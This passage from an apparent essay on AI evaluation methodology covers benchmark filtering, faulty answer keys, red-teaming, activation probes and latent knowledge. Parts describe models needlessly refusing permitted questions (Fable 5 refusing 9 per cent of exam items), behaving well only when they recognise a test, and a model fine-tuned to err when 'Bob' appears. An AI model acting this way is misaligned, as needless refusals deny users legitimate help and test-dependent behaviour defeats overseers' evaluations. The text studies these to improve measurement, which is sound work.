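Humanity's Last Exam is the best-known benchmark of this kind (Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and HLE Contributors Consortium, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, Nature, January 2026). Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed to its 2,500 questions, 41 per cent of which are mathematical. One question asks how many paired tendons a particular bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes for the best questions.

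Contributors first had to test each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and a text-only question on two other versions of o1 as well. If the question required a short written answer, every model had to fail. If it was multiple choice, one model could be right, because it might have guessed. If six models guessed at random among five options, this allowance would raise the share of questions that pass the test from 26 to 66 per cent.

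The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed the filter. Expert reviewers then cut these down to the public exam and a private set, which the organisers keep to check whether developers have trained on the public questions.

At release, the four main filtering models scored between 2.7 per cent (GPT-4o) and 8.0 per cent (o1). GPT-5 later reached 25.3 per cent, and Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think held the record in February 2026, with 48.4 per cent. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* lists Claude Fable 5 at 55.5 per cent on the 2,158 questions without images.

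By October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) had replaced the exam in its index with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68 per cent, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 64. Both answered 78 per cent of the reasoning questions correctly, but on the knowledge questions Claude Opus 5.5 scored only 58 per cent and GPT-6 Astra only 50. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had taken first place by November, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

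The models have clearly improved a lot, but these scores come from three different sets of questions, and developers have had access to the public ones since early 2025. How the organisers chose the questions also affects what the scores mean.

### Failures that were only bad luck

Suppose a model answers each of 1,000 questions correctly 90 per cent of the time, and all its errors are random slips. A tester asks each question four times and keeps those that the model gets wrong at least once:

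> 1,000 × (1 − 0.9⁴) ≈ 344

On the attempts she used to choose them, the model scored about 71 per cent on these 344 questions. If she runs it again, it will score about 90 per cent, because they are no harder for it than the 656 she discarded. She hasn't found anything that the model confuses with the truth. If she made a trivial update to the model between the two runs, she might wrongly credit the update with a 19-point improvement. To avoid this, she should choose the questions using one set of attempts and score the model on another.

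A real pool of questions usually produces both slips and confusions. Suppose that on 900 questions the model slips 5 per cent of the time, and on the other 100 it fails 90 per cent of the time because it confuses the truth with an alternative. The table shows how many questions she can expect to keep under three rules.

| Rule for keeping a question | Kept because of slips | Kept because of confusions | Share due to slips |
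|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong on a single attempt | 45 | 90 | 33% |
| Wrong at least once in four attempts | 167 | 100 | 63% |
| Wrong on all four attempts | 0 | 66 | 0% |

Repeating each question more times makes the benchmark worse if one failure is enough to keep a question, but better if the model must fail every time. Requiring failure every time loses about a third of the real confusions, but that is usually worth it to remove the slips.

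Requiring several models to fail works in much the same way, provided that their chance errors are independent. Such errors account for few of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, because the models used for filtering scored no more than 8.0 per cent when they took the finished exam afresh. They would have scored far higher if most of their earlier failures had been chance errors. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI attribute the points these models did score to noise, since a model can guess right on one attempt and wrong on another. They warn that small gains near zero are weak evidence of progress.

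CritPt v2, a physics benchmark, used the opposite rule. To make a harder subset, Artificial Analysis started with 70 research-level questions and removed the 30 that seven leading models had all solved on all five attempts. A single failure in 35 attempts was therefore enough to keep a question. If every model had a 99 per cent chance of solving a question on each attempt, the question would still have been kept about 30 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent, it would almost always have been kept. The best score on the remaining 40 questions was 72 per cent, so many of them are evidently hard, but the subset probably includes some that were kept only because a leading model made a chance error.

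### Faulty questions

Even a strict filter keeps questions whose answer key is wrong, because a model that answers them correctly is always marked wrong. Suppose 30 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong key, and the model answers 90 per cent of the other 970 correctly. It fails 97 sound questions and all 30 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 3 per cent to 24 per cent after filtering. A better model that answers 99 per cent of the sound questions correctly fails only about ten of them, so about three-quarters of the questions kept are faulty. Adversarial benchmarks therefore need more careful checking as models improve.

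Few people can judge the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, so checking them was difficult. Reviewers checked whether questions followed the guidelines, but the organisers didn't expect them to verify every solution in full. In a later audit, students from leading American universities worked through 200 questions, and the organisers, authors and auditors discussed the disputed ones. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI estimate from this audit that experts disagree with 15.4 per cent of the public answers. For questions on biology, chemistry and health, the estimate was about 18 per cent, or 25 per cent if one dissenting expert was enough to make a question disputed.

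Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked all 2,500 questions with outside experts, language models and their own reviewers. They approved 668 as released, repaired 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. The answers to the repaired and uncertain questions were not necessarily wrong, because the faults they counted include bad notation and errors in the worked solutions, and they marked a question as uncertain if settling it required expertise they lacked.

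The effect on scores gives a better idea of how much the faults mattered. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher overall on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose original wording or answer had been wrong. If nearly all the overall gain came from those questions, they made up about a quarter of the set. Experts made the final decisions, but language models helped find the faults and suggest corrections, so some new answers may lean towards what models tend to say.

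These faults also limit the score a model can get by answering correctly. If the answer key were wrong on all of the 15.4 per cent of questions that experts dispute, a model that always gave the true answer would score about 85 per cent on the original exam.

### Questions that suit one model's errors

A filter can find real confusions in sound questions and still give a misleading ranking. Suppose two models each consistently get the same 800 of 1,000 questions right and fail the other 200 whenever they are tested, but only 100 of the questions they fail are the same for both models. If the tester keeps only the questions that the first model fails, the first model scores 0 per cent on the new benchmark and the second scores 50. Filtering with the second model reverses the scores, so neither result shows which model knows more.

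A tester can reduce the problem by filtering with several models from different developers and leaving those models out of the final ranking. The same caution applies to Humanity's First Exam, for which Kelly and colleagues looked for simple questions that a leading model surprisingly failed.

Models that weren't used to filter the questions in Humanity's Last Exam also scored low on it. DeepSeek R1, from the same period as o1, scored 8.5 per cent on the questions without images, and the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 7.8 per cent on the whole exam, both close to o1's 8.0 per cent. The questions were evidently hard for other models of the time too, and weren't just a collection of mistakes peculiar to o1.

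Filtering also distorts measures of confidence. Suppose a model is 80 per cent confident on a large set of questions and right on exactly 80 per cent of them. Its confidence is accurate, but if we keep only the questions it got wrong, it will look very overconfident. This must explain part of the error that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI found in the models they used for filtering. They asked each model how confident it was in its answers and compared this with how often it was right. The calibration error, a measure of the typical gap between the two, was 89 points for GPT-4o and 83 for o1, which they take as a sign that models don't recognise when a question is beyond them. GPT-5, which wasn't used for filtering, had a smaller but still large error of 50 points.

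### Red-teaming

Red-teamers search beyond a fixed set of questions for inputs on which a model fails or misbehaves, and can use what they learn from one attempt to choose the next. In Goldman's terms, they look for a relevant alternative that the model can't tell from the truth. For the mushroom app, they might look for a photograph of a destroying angel that it labels as a field mushroom.

One such photograph refutes the claim that the app can always tell the two species apart, but not the claim that it is right 99 per cent of the time. It also doesn't show how often users will meet the problem. If red-teamers find five failures in 1,000 attempts, the rate of 0.5 per cent applies only to the photographs they tried, which they picked because they expected them to cause trouble.

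The company should confirm a failure before anyone relies on it. An expert should check that the mushroom is a destroying angel, and someone should run the photograph through the app again to see whether the error recurs. The company must also decide whether the alternative is relevant. A photograph so dark that no expert could name the mushroom shows little about the app's ability to recognise one in daylight, although it may show that the app should decline to answer more often.

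A search that finds no failures is much harder to interpret. A team of mushroom experts and a team of people who have never picked a mushroom could both spend a week on the app and report no failures. The experts' report would be stronger evidence that the app is reliable, but we couldn't say how much stronger. The company could test each team by giving it a version of the app with a known fault. If a team misses the fault, its reports of no failures are weak evidence. Finding the fault shows that a team can find faults of that kind, but the app may have other kinds.

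### How much a clean run of random trials shows

Random trials are different, because they put a number on what an absence of failures shows. Suppose the company draws 300 photographs of destroying angels at random from those that users have sent, and the app gets all of them right. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The company can look for the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

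> (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 300, this gives p = 0.99 per cent. The company can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. The bound is approximately 3/n, so lowering it to one failure in 10,000 would require testing about 30,000 photographs of a fairly rare mushroom without a failure.

The bound applies only to the kind of photograph the company sampled. If it had drawn 300 photographs from everything users send, and one in 200 of those showed a destroying angel, the sample would have a 22 per cent chance of containing none. A test without errors would then be good evidence that the app's overall error rate is low, but it would provide almost no evidence about the deadliest mistake.

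The trials also have to be independent. *VeRA* (2026) describes a way to generate new versions of mathematics problems. Experts found no errors in 209 generated problems, which puts the error rate below 1.4 per cent if each problem counts as a separate trial. But problems in the same family share a program that computes their answers, so a mistake in the program could make all of their answers wrong. Counting each of the 149 families once raises the bound to 2.0 per cent. A tester who asks a model 300 slightly different versions of ten questions may have little more than ten independent trials.

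A red team can't use the formula even if it makes 300 attempts. It doesn't draw its attempts at random from any population, so there is no failure rate for the formula to estimate. Each attempt also depends on the results of earlier ones. Finding nothing in 300 attempts may be better evidence than 300 random trials if the team is skilled, or much worse if the team kept trying the same unpromising idea. A company that wants both kinds of evidence has to run both kinds of test and report the results separately.

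### Refusals that depend on a word

Red-teamers often look for harmful requests that a model will carry out. When the model refuses one, the refusal can be lucky, just as a correct answer can. Suppose a model refuses every request that contains the word "kill". It can't tell someone who asks how to kill a neighbour from a programmer who asks how to kill a process (stop a running program), so it refuses both.

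A model that refuses every request containing a particular alarming word would get full marks on a test made up only of harmful requests with that word in them. XSTest, released in 2023, was designed to expose this behaviour. It has 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, many of which share an alarming word with them, and 200 harmful requests for contrast. OR-Bench, released in 2024, has about 80,000 automatically written requests that a model might needlessly refuse. If testers pair each harmful request with a harmless one that shares the word, and give credit only when the model handles both correctly, the word-spotting model scores 0 per cent, as does a model that helps with everything.

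Strong models still refuse some requests needlessly. In 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that pass suspicious requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said that the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its benchmarks in June, they were triggered in about 8 per cent of tasks, mostly science questions. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9 per cent of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, although the exam's rules had prohibited questions related to weapons of mass destruction.

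Most of these refusals were presumably false alarms, but the 9 per cent figure alone doesn't show how well the safeguards distinguish harmful questions from harmless ones. If the safeguards also stopped 99 per cent of harmful science questions, they discriminated fairly well, and Anthropic may have accepted some false alarms to avoid missing a dangerous request. If they stopped only 9 per cent of harmful questions, they did no better than refusing at random. Testers need to measure both rates, using harmful and harmless requests that are as similar as possible.

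The refusals also make the exam score harder to interpret, because Fable 5's 55.5 per cent includes answers that Opus 4.8 gave in its place. Several of those points may belong to the older model. When testers counted refusals as failures, Fable 5 fell well down some rankings. The combined score is useful to people who want to use the product, since they will get Opus 4.8's answers too, but a measure of what Fable 5 itself can distinguish should leave those answers out.

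### Good behaviour that depends on recognising a test

A model may also behave well because it is responding to signs that it is being tested. Drivers who slow down only when they see a speed camera have a perfect record on roads with visible cameras, but that record doesn't cover the relevant alternative, a road without one.

Suppose a model recognises 90 of 100 scenarios as tests and behaves well in all 90, but in only five of the other ten. It scores 95 per cent, but in real use, where nothing resembles a test, it might behave well only half the time. Running more scenarios of the same kind won't correct this, because random trials support claims only about the population they come from, which here is tests.

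The tester can check this with another matched pair, keeping the request the same and changing only the signs of a test, such as an invented company name or a suspiciously tidy set of files. If the model behaves well in both versions, those signs don't explain its behaviour. But the model may respond to signs that no person would notice, so she can't be sure she has found them all. She can also compare the results with records of ordinary use, as long as the requests are similar.

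When a model writes out its reasoning, a tester can separate the runs in which that reasoning refers to a possible test. If the model behaves better in those runs, recognising the test may be the cause, but the most artificial scenarios may also be the easiest to behave well in. A model can also recognise a test without referring to it in its written reasoning.

Recognising a test can make a model look worse as well as better. A model that correctly concludes that a scenario is fictional may play along with a request it would refuse from a real user. Behaviour that depends on recognising the test, whether good or bad, is a poor guide to how the model would behave in real use.

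### Giving up a right answer under false argument

Testers can also search for failures by arguing with a model. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of a model spend 16 rounds discussing a single fact, such as the mother tongue of the mathematician Thomas Stieltjes, which was Dutch. In some groups, the researchers told one or three of the copies to keep arguing for a particular wrong answer, such as English. After each round, the researchers privately asked the other copies for their answers.

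They tested six models on 143 questions from three datasets. When nobody argued for the wrong answer, 0.6 per cent of the copies gave it in the end. With one arguer, this rose to 44.8 per cent of the other copies, and with three, to 60.5 per cent. A larger group gave little protection. On the same questions, a copy alone with one arguer ended with the wrong answer 45.6 per cent of the time, compared with 39.3 per cent in a group of ten, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

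Before the discussion, Tencent's HY3-preview and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B each answered 85 per cent of the questions in one dataset correctly. With three arguers present, GPT-OSS-120B ended with the wrong answer on 80 per cent of the facts it had known, and HY3 on only 25 per cent. A benchmark that asked each question once, without discussion, would have scored them the same. The dataset supplied only 40 questions, so each model knew about 34 of the facts, but a gap of 55 points is too large to attribute to the small sample. The study shows that equally accurate models can differ in how well they resist argument, but it tested only six models, too few to show how often this happens.

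Huang and colleagues first asked each copy privately to answer using both its knowledge and the discussion, so the wrong answers might just have been reports of what the group seemed to think. But when they asked for the copy's own view instead, 86.4 per cent of the wrong answers stayed wrong, so they weren't just reports of the group's view. The effect varied by model, with the share of wrong answers falling from 69.8 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma 4 but only from 74.0 to 71.2 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B.

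GPT-OSS-120B may have known the facts it gave up, since a person can know something and later lose confidence in it because of misleading evidence. If a colleague I trust mistakenly tells me that a three o'clock meeting has moved, I may stop believing that it is at three, and so lose knowledge I had a minute earlier. The models haven't lost knowledge even in that sense, because the discussion doesn't change their internal settings. If we ask about Stieltjes in a new conversation, we should expect the original answer.

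Nozick's requirement to hold the method fixed supports the same conclusion. A model that answers "Dutch" when asked alone is relying on what it learned in training, but one that answers "English" after 16 rounds is relying at least partly on what the others said. The failure of the second method doesn't show that the first was unreliable. A copy's chance of switching in a given round also rose from 9 per cent when no other ordinary copy had switched to 66 per cent when five or more had. The copies may have been responding to how many others had switched, although it could also be that every copy switches more easily on less familiar facts.

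Yielding is still some evidence about how well a model knows a fact. In the earlier experiments on neighbouring facts, misleading context harmed answers more when the model was less reliable on related questions. Yielding would be stronger evidence in arithmetic, where a model can check its answer. If it answers that 17 × 24 is 408, then switches to 398 because three others insist on it, it has changed a correct answer without multiplying again to check.

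For someone who plans to use a model in group discussions, the relevant method of reaching an answer includes the discussion. A right answer from GPT-OSS-120B at the end of such a discussion is much less secure than the same answer from a fresh conversation, because the model would often have answered wrongly if someone had argued for a wrong answer.

HY3's resistance also doesn't show that it can tell good arguments from bad ones, because it might refuse to change any answer, including its wrong ones. A tester could check this by adding discussions in which the others argue for the correct answer to questions the model got wrong. A model that switches equally often in both kinds of discussion is following the group, and one that never switches is keeping its answers whether or not they are right. Only a model that usually accepts the true answers and rejects the false ones is distinguishing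 between them.

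## Eliciting what a model can tell apart

A model that gives a wrong answer may still be able to distinguish the true answer from the alternative. Claude Opus 5 could do this when asked only whether a design was feasible. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do or what it takes to be true, and a tester can do too little or too much of it.

Suppose the mushroom app labels a photograph of a destroying angel "white mushroom". Unless the company then asks for the species, it may never find out that the app can name it. If the company instead asks, "Isn't this a destroying angel, given the sac at the base of the stem?" and the app says yes, the question has supplied both the name and the evidence, and the app might have said yes just as readily about a field mushroom. Counting the best of twenty guesses would also make the app look more able than it is, as pass@k does for a model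 that guesses blindly.

### Guarding against both errors

The company should collect photographs of both species and split them into a development set and a held-out set, with all photographs of the same mushroom in the same set. It can try any number of methods on the development set, such as rewording the question, offering two names to choose from, adding worked examples or telling the app to reason before answering. It should then choose one method, including the number of attempts and how to mark unclear replies, and run it once on the held-out set. If it tried fifty prompts on the held-out set and reported the best score, part of that score would be luck.

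A good result needs a control that the app should fail, such as a partial-input test using the same photographs with the mushrooms blacked out. A score well above chance on this control would mean that the prompt or the background contains clues to the species.

To interpret a poor result, a tester needs the opposite control, a model that has the ability but doesn't show it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes how to make one by fine-tuning a language model (training it further) to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. The tester can use prompts without "Bob" to find out what the model can answer. If her method can't recover those answers when "Bob" is present, then the method's failure on another model is weak evidence that the other model lacks the ability.

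### Training a probe

Researchers can also bypass a model's answers and examine its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a text. To train a probe for truth, they run statements they know to be true or false through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually for the last word or word fragment. This gives a list of numbers, h, for each statement. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

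> p(true) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training changes only w and b, not the language model, until the probe gives true statements high probabilities and false ones low. The researchers then test the probe on new statements.

The probe may learn the distinction from its labels, even if the language model doesn't draw it. Activations carry a good deal of information about the words in a statement, so a probe with thousands of weights could learn that statements containing "never" are usually false, even if the model doesn't use this pattern. The probe's success shows only that the activations contain enough information to draw the distinction.

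As controls, researchers can keep whole topics out of the training set, or train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels to see how much it can memorise. They can also give a separate classifier the text alone, or test the probe on statements where a likely shortcut gives the wrong answer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) used negation for this last test. Probes trained on simple factual statements were almost perfect from the fourth layer onwards. But on negated versions of the statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 ranked nearly all the false ones above the true ones, as we would expect if they detected whether "Paris" and "France" belong together and ignored the "not". Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds of statement.

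Any property that accompanies truth in the training examples can cause the same problem. If a model always gave the answer its instructions prescribed, and that answer was always true, a probe for truth can't be distinguished from a probe for the prescribed answer. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) concludes that researchers need test cases in which the true answer and the prescribed answer differ. Timing can also be such a property. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe compared a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question and scored the correct one higher in 74 per cent of 73 pairs. But in a second set of 237 pairs, the correct response reached its final answer later than the incorrect one 78 per cent of the time, so the probe may have been detecting lateness rather than correctness.

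### A model that always answers yes

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave 1,200 logic problems to Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. Each problem listed premises and a conclusion, and the model had to answer YES if the conclusion followed and NO if it didn't. Half the conclusions followed, and the other half had a single change that made them invalid. The model answered YES every time, so its answers showed no sign that it could tell valid conclusions from invalid ones.

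The researchers trained a linear probe on 29 of the 30 logical structures in the problems and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. The probe scored a random valid conclusion higher than a random invalid one 96 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This measure, the AUC, depends only on how a method ranks the items.

Most of this information had also reached the model's output. Before it answers, a language model gives every possible next word a score, and here it chose whichever of YES and NO scored higher. YES always won, but it won by more when the conclusion was valid, which gave an AUC of 0.89 without any probe. The researchers therefore moved the cut-off:

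> answer YES if score(YES) − score(NO) > τ

They set τ on 29 structures and tested it on the thirtieth, and accuracy rose from 50 to 81 per cent.

Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, raising accuracy to 81.4 per cent. The examples mainly shifted the scores so that the model answered YES about half the time. They hardly improved the ranking, with AUC rising from 0.880 to 0.893. This is good evidence that the model already had the ability and did not learn it from the examples. Reasoning at length raised accuracy to 90.2 per cent, which may mean that the model worked through some of the logic it had skipped when answering quickly.

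In the 8-billion-parameter model of the same family, the probe's AUC was only 0.008 above that of the output scores. The model's accuracy fell to 84.8 per cent because it wrote neither YES nor NO in 113 of its 1,200 replies. When the researchers allowed it only those two words, it scored 94.3 per cent.

They also checked whether the small model's probe depended on the premises. A probe still reached 0.82 without them, so much of its success came from how plausible the conclusion sounded. But some invalid conclusions had been made by reordering the same words to swap the roles of two things. On these, the probe reached 0.92 with the premises and only 0.59 without them, so it must have drawn on something the model had worked out from the premises.

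They also tested the method on a task where it should find almost nothing. The model read a description of an ant's moves on a grid and had to say whether the ant ended at a given position. Each false position was the true end point of another path, so the position alone did not reveal the answer. The small model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six steps, the output scores reached an AUC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58, both close to guessing. The model's answers were equally uninformative in both tasks, but they hid a strong ability only in the logic task.

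### Answers ranked first but never written

Logic problems have only two answers, while a question about a fact may have thousands of plausible wrong ones. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a fact by comparing answers in pairs. Let A be the set of right answers to a question q, including different ways of writing them, and let W be the set of plausible wrong ones. A scoring method S uses the model to give each answer a number. The degree of knowledge is the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

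> K(q; S) = (number of pairs a in A, w in W with S(q, a) > S(q, w)) / (|A| × |W|)

The full definition averages K over every phrasing of the question, although the experiment used only one. A model knows the fact completely (K* = 1) if every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

K depends on the scoring method, so the researchers could compare what a model expresses with what its activations contain. They used three output-based methods: the probability that the model writes the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when shown it. The internal method was a linear probe on the activations. A model has hidden knowledge if the probe gives a clearly higher average K than every output-based method.

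The table shows how Gemma-2-9B scored answers to "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58.

| Answer | Right? | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
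| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | | **3 of 8** | **5 of 8** | **8 of 8** |

The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, added the reference answer if it was missing, and had another model mark them all. The probe gave a higher K than the best output-based method for every combination of model and question type. On average, the probe's K was 40 per cent higher, so if the output-based method ranked half the pairs correctly, the probe would rank 70 per cent correctly. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma but only 14 per cent for Llama-3-8B.

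For 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong answer even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2 per cent when the researchers counted only questions where no other version of the right answer appeared either and the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1 per cent.

Moving the cut-off repaired Qwen3-0.6B, but a misplaced cut-off can't explain this gap, because K only compares answers with each other. The probe's training may have given it a shortcut, though. The right answers matched the reference database's wording exactly, while the wrong ones were generated by the model at a setting that makes its output more random. The probe could have learned to score answers higher when they look like database entries, which would favour the reference answer when it was added. Ranking the reference answer against wrong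 answers from the same database, such as other people's spouses, would show how much this matters.

The practical gain was also modest. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 sampled raised average accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. Accuracy would have reached 32.0 per cent if the list had always included the reference answer.

### How close this comes to Goldman's condition

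K* = 1 resembles Goldman's condition, but only for a particular list of wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues took the wrong answers from the model itself because random companies would be too easy to reject, whereas BMW is a wrong answer that Gemma actually gives. But a model's own mistakes may leave out the alternative that matters most. If the mushroom app never produces the name "destroying angel", a test built this way would not check whether the app can reject that name for a field mushroom. Each model is also tested on a different list, so one model may have a higher K than another only because its wrong answers were easier to reject.

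The ranking also doesn't show what would happen if an alternative were true. A method that preferred names appearing in the question would put both Volvo answers first and get all eight pairs right. To rule this out, a tester could ask which company makes the B58 engine and see whether BMW now comes first.

Even a perfect ranking by the probe wouldn't make Gemma's answer knowledge. Gemma believes that the answer is BMW, in the thin sense of belief that Fierro and colleagues use, because it gives BMW a far higher probability than the alternatives. Its activations may contain the information needed for a better answer, but Gemma will still usually answer "BMW" when asked about the bus.

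### Whether activations usually add anything

Later work suggests that a probe's advantage depends heavily on which output method it is compared with. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used 50 labelled questions to find the average difference between a model's activations for right and wrong answers, then scored new answers by that difference. They tested 12 models on three multiple-choice knowledge benchmarks. In all 36 combinations of model and benchmark, this probe did worse than the best method that let the model choose a lettered option, by 3.4 to 26.0 points. In 34 of them, it did better than the weaker method of scoring how probable each answer's text was. A researcher who reported only the second comparison would conclude that the models knew more than they expressed.

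TruthfulQA was the exception: activations did better in 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41.3 points. But scoring the answers without their questions kept 96 per cent of that accuracy, and TruthfulQA's options are known to leak cues, so the method could be using a shortcut. However, it also worked on separate true and false statements, which suggests that it detected something about truth as well.

Other gains are small. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that adding activations to information from the outputs raised the AUC for detecting errors by 0.002 to 0.060. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points. Its proposed explanation is that activations must encode refusal because the model itself decides to refuse, whereas the model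 need not represent correctness, which depends on whether the answer matches the world.

Other cases of unused information are clearer. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) found that models make mistakes when asked whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. Yet on a restricted kind of text, a linear probe on several small models recovered the size of such numbers with an error of about 2.3 per cent. That would easily separate 570 from 700 but might not separate 570 from 580, which differ by less than 2 per cent, so the models' failure on their hardest comparisons could still come from a lack of precision.

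### Looking for truth without labels

All these probes need examples that people have already marked as true or false, which is a problem if the aim is to learn something from a model that people don't know. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposed a method without labels, contrast-consistent search. It turns each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A probe gives them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises this loss over all the questions:

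> (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second discourages the probe from giving both statements a probability of 0.5. The hope was that few features of a model's activations other than truth would satisfy both conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that a probe can get a perfect loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. Let h be 1 if a question has the property, such as an even number of letters, and 0 if it doesn't. Set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The two always add up to 1, so the first term of the loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the second term is zero too. The proof shows that the loss doesn't favour truth over other such properties, but it doesn't show that training will find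 a probe that tracks one of them.

Farquhar and colleagues found that training can produce probes that detect something other than a review's sentiment. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each review. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, and many probes separated Banana from Shed perfectly. When the text included a random opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", the probes predicted Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues note that these probes may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice.

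The method does subtract the average difference between statements ending in "Yes" and "No", which would otherwise dominate. But as *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out, the next most prominent feature need not be knowledge. A language model may also learn to represent what other people believe, since this helps it predict what they write, and a character's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Farquhar and colleagues suggest comparing any such method with a probe with random weights as a floor and a probe trained on labels as a ceiling.

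### Whether right answers have stable support

Even a well-tested probe usually examines a model's activations for one wording of a question. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests whether true and false statements remain separable when their wording is less like what the model probably saw in training, and concludes that the separation relies on superficial resemblance to training data.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, measured how far the activations for a question move when its wording, format, context or language changes. They used 4,411 facts and mathematics problems and 16 models. After removing the shift that a given change causes in all questions, they divided the remaining movement by the typical distance between two different items of the same kind. With d for the result, stability is roughly:

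> stability = 1 / (1 + d)

A score of 1 means the activations didn't move, and 0.5 means they moved as far as the distance between two different facts.

Qwen2.5-7B was more accurate on new versions of questions it had originally answered correctly when its activations were stable across the other versions (83.8 per cent) than when they were unstable (66.3 per cent). Larger or more accurate models weren't always more stable. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 had higher average accuracy than the 14-billion one (81.1 per cent against 78.4) but lower stability (0.480 against 0.545).

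This supports the idea that two equally correct answers can differ in how secure they are. But common facts may simply have both stable activations and reliable answers, without one causing the other. Once the researchers had accounted for the model, the type of fact and the kind of rewording, adding the measure raised the AUC for predicting whether an answer would change by only 0.012. The scores are also hard to interpret. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.407 on facts, which means its activations moved about one and a half times the distance between two different facts, yet it usually kept its answer. Much of the movement must therefore have had little to do with the answer.

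A further experiment gives more direct evidence of what produces the answers. The researchers took altered questions and replaced the activations in the last quarter of the layers with those from the original question. This restored the right answer in 87 per cent of cases, compared with 7 per cent when the activations came from a different fact of the same type. The late activations evidently carry information about the particular fact, and the model can use it.

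### Recognising an answer and producing it

A tester can also ask a model to choose the right answer instead of writing one. People usually find recognising easier than producing. By contrast, *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) found that models of the time, including GPT-4, often outperformed people at generating text and images, but did worse than people at choosing between answers and at answering questions about what they had generated.

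In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that current reasoning models can usually recognise their own bad answers. Their benchmark asks models to write as someone from 1831 to 1930 might have, for example as an Indian historian in the 1920s. They showed each model its own low-scoring answers beside the authentic ones. The reasoning models rejected their own answers 71 to 84 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Underwood and colleagues suggest that historical imitation may be unusually easy to criticise, or that reasoning has changed the balance between producing good answers and recognising them.

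The two results are compatible because the 2023 study compared models with people and the 2026 one compared them with chance. A model could recognise its own bad answers better than chance but less well than a person would. This may not require reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues tested three ordinary models from 2024 or earlier, which ranked answers better by judging whether each was correct than by how likely they were to write it.

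Recognition is also easier than writing in one respect, because a model in a forced choice only has to prefer the truth to one alternative, rather than find a good answer among countless possibilities. In *Chronologic*, a model could pick the authentic answer by its style, since a trained classifier could easily tell even the best models' prose from authentic writing. And a model that rejects its bad answer when the authentic one is beside it might still accept the same answer alone, as a user would see it. A tester could check this by showing good and bad answers one at a time.

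### When training reveals an ability and when it teaches one

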